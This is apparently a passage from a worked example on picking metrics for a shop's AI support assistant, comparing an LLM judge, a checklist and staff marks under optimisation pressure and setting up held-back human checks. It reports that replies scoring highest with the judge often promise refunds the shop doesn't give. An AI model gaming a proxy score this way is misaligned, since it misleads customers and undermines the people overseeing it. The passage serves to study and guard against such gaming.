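| Judge's mark | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.37 | $0.001 | Seconds |
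| Checklist | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.29 | $0.005 | Seconds |
| Staff mark | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.55 | $3 | One day |

Some fall in correlation is normal among the top replies, and the fourth column shows how much to expect if the metric and the ratings are jointly normal. The correlations for the checklist and staff marks fall by about that much, but the judge's correlation almost disappears. When the shop reads the replies the judge scored highest, it finds that many promise refunds the shop doesn't give.

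Staff marks are the closest proxy, but having staff score 16 drafts for every question would cost $96,000 a day, and customers would have to wait until the next day for a reply. The checklist would cost $160 a day and the judge $32.

The choice between those two depends on the optimisation pressure. Suppose the judge's mark is linearly related to the goal up to its top tenth and carries no information above that. The table gives the expected improvement over a random draft, in standard deviations.

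| Number of drafts | Judge's mark | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 1.51 |

With four drafts, the shop should use the judge, which is the closer proxy and costs less. With 16, the checklist is only slightly better, which alone might not justify its extra cost. But the shop also plans to train on the metric, which will put much more optimization pressure on it, so it chooses the checklist. Staff can also see which checklist item a reply failed, which makes problems easier to fix.

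None of the three metrics covers privacy, so the shop blocks any draft that contains another customer's details. If privacy were just part of the score, a reply's helpfulness could outweigh a leak. Before launch, the shop asks staff to write bad replies that pass the checklist. It also checks whether replies with equal scores are equally good for native and non-native English speakers, and runs an A/B test to see whether raising the checklist score reduces repeat complaints.

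The shop uses staff marks as its held-back measure. Each day, staff mark 50 randomly chosen replies that the shop has sent, which costs $150. The shop never uses these marks to train the assistant or choose drafts. After a week it has 350 marks, enough to estimate the average mark to within about 0.1 standard deviations. Because the checklist has already selected these replies, its correlation with staff marks will be lower on them than on ordinary replies. The shop therefore compares each week's correlation with the first week's, not with the original figure.

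If the checklist score keeps rising during training while the average staff mark stays flat or falls, the shop pauses training and reads the highest-scoring replies. It also reviews the checklist every three months, and whenever it changes its refund policy or the underlying language model.
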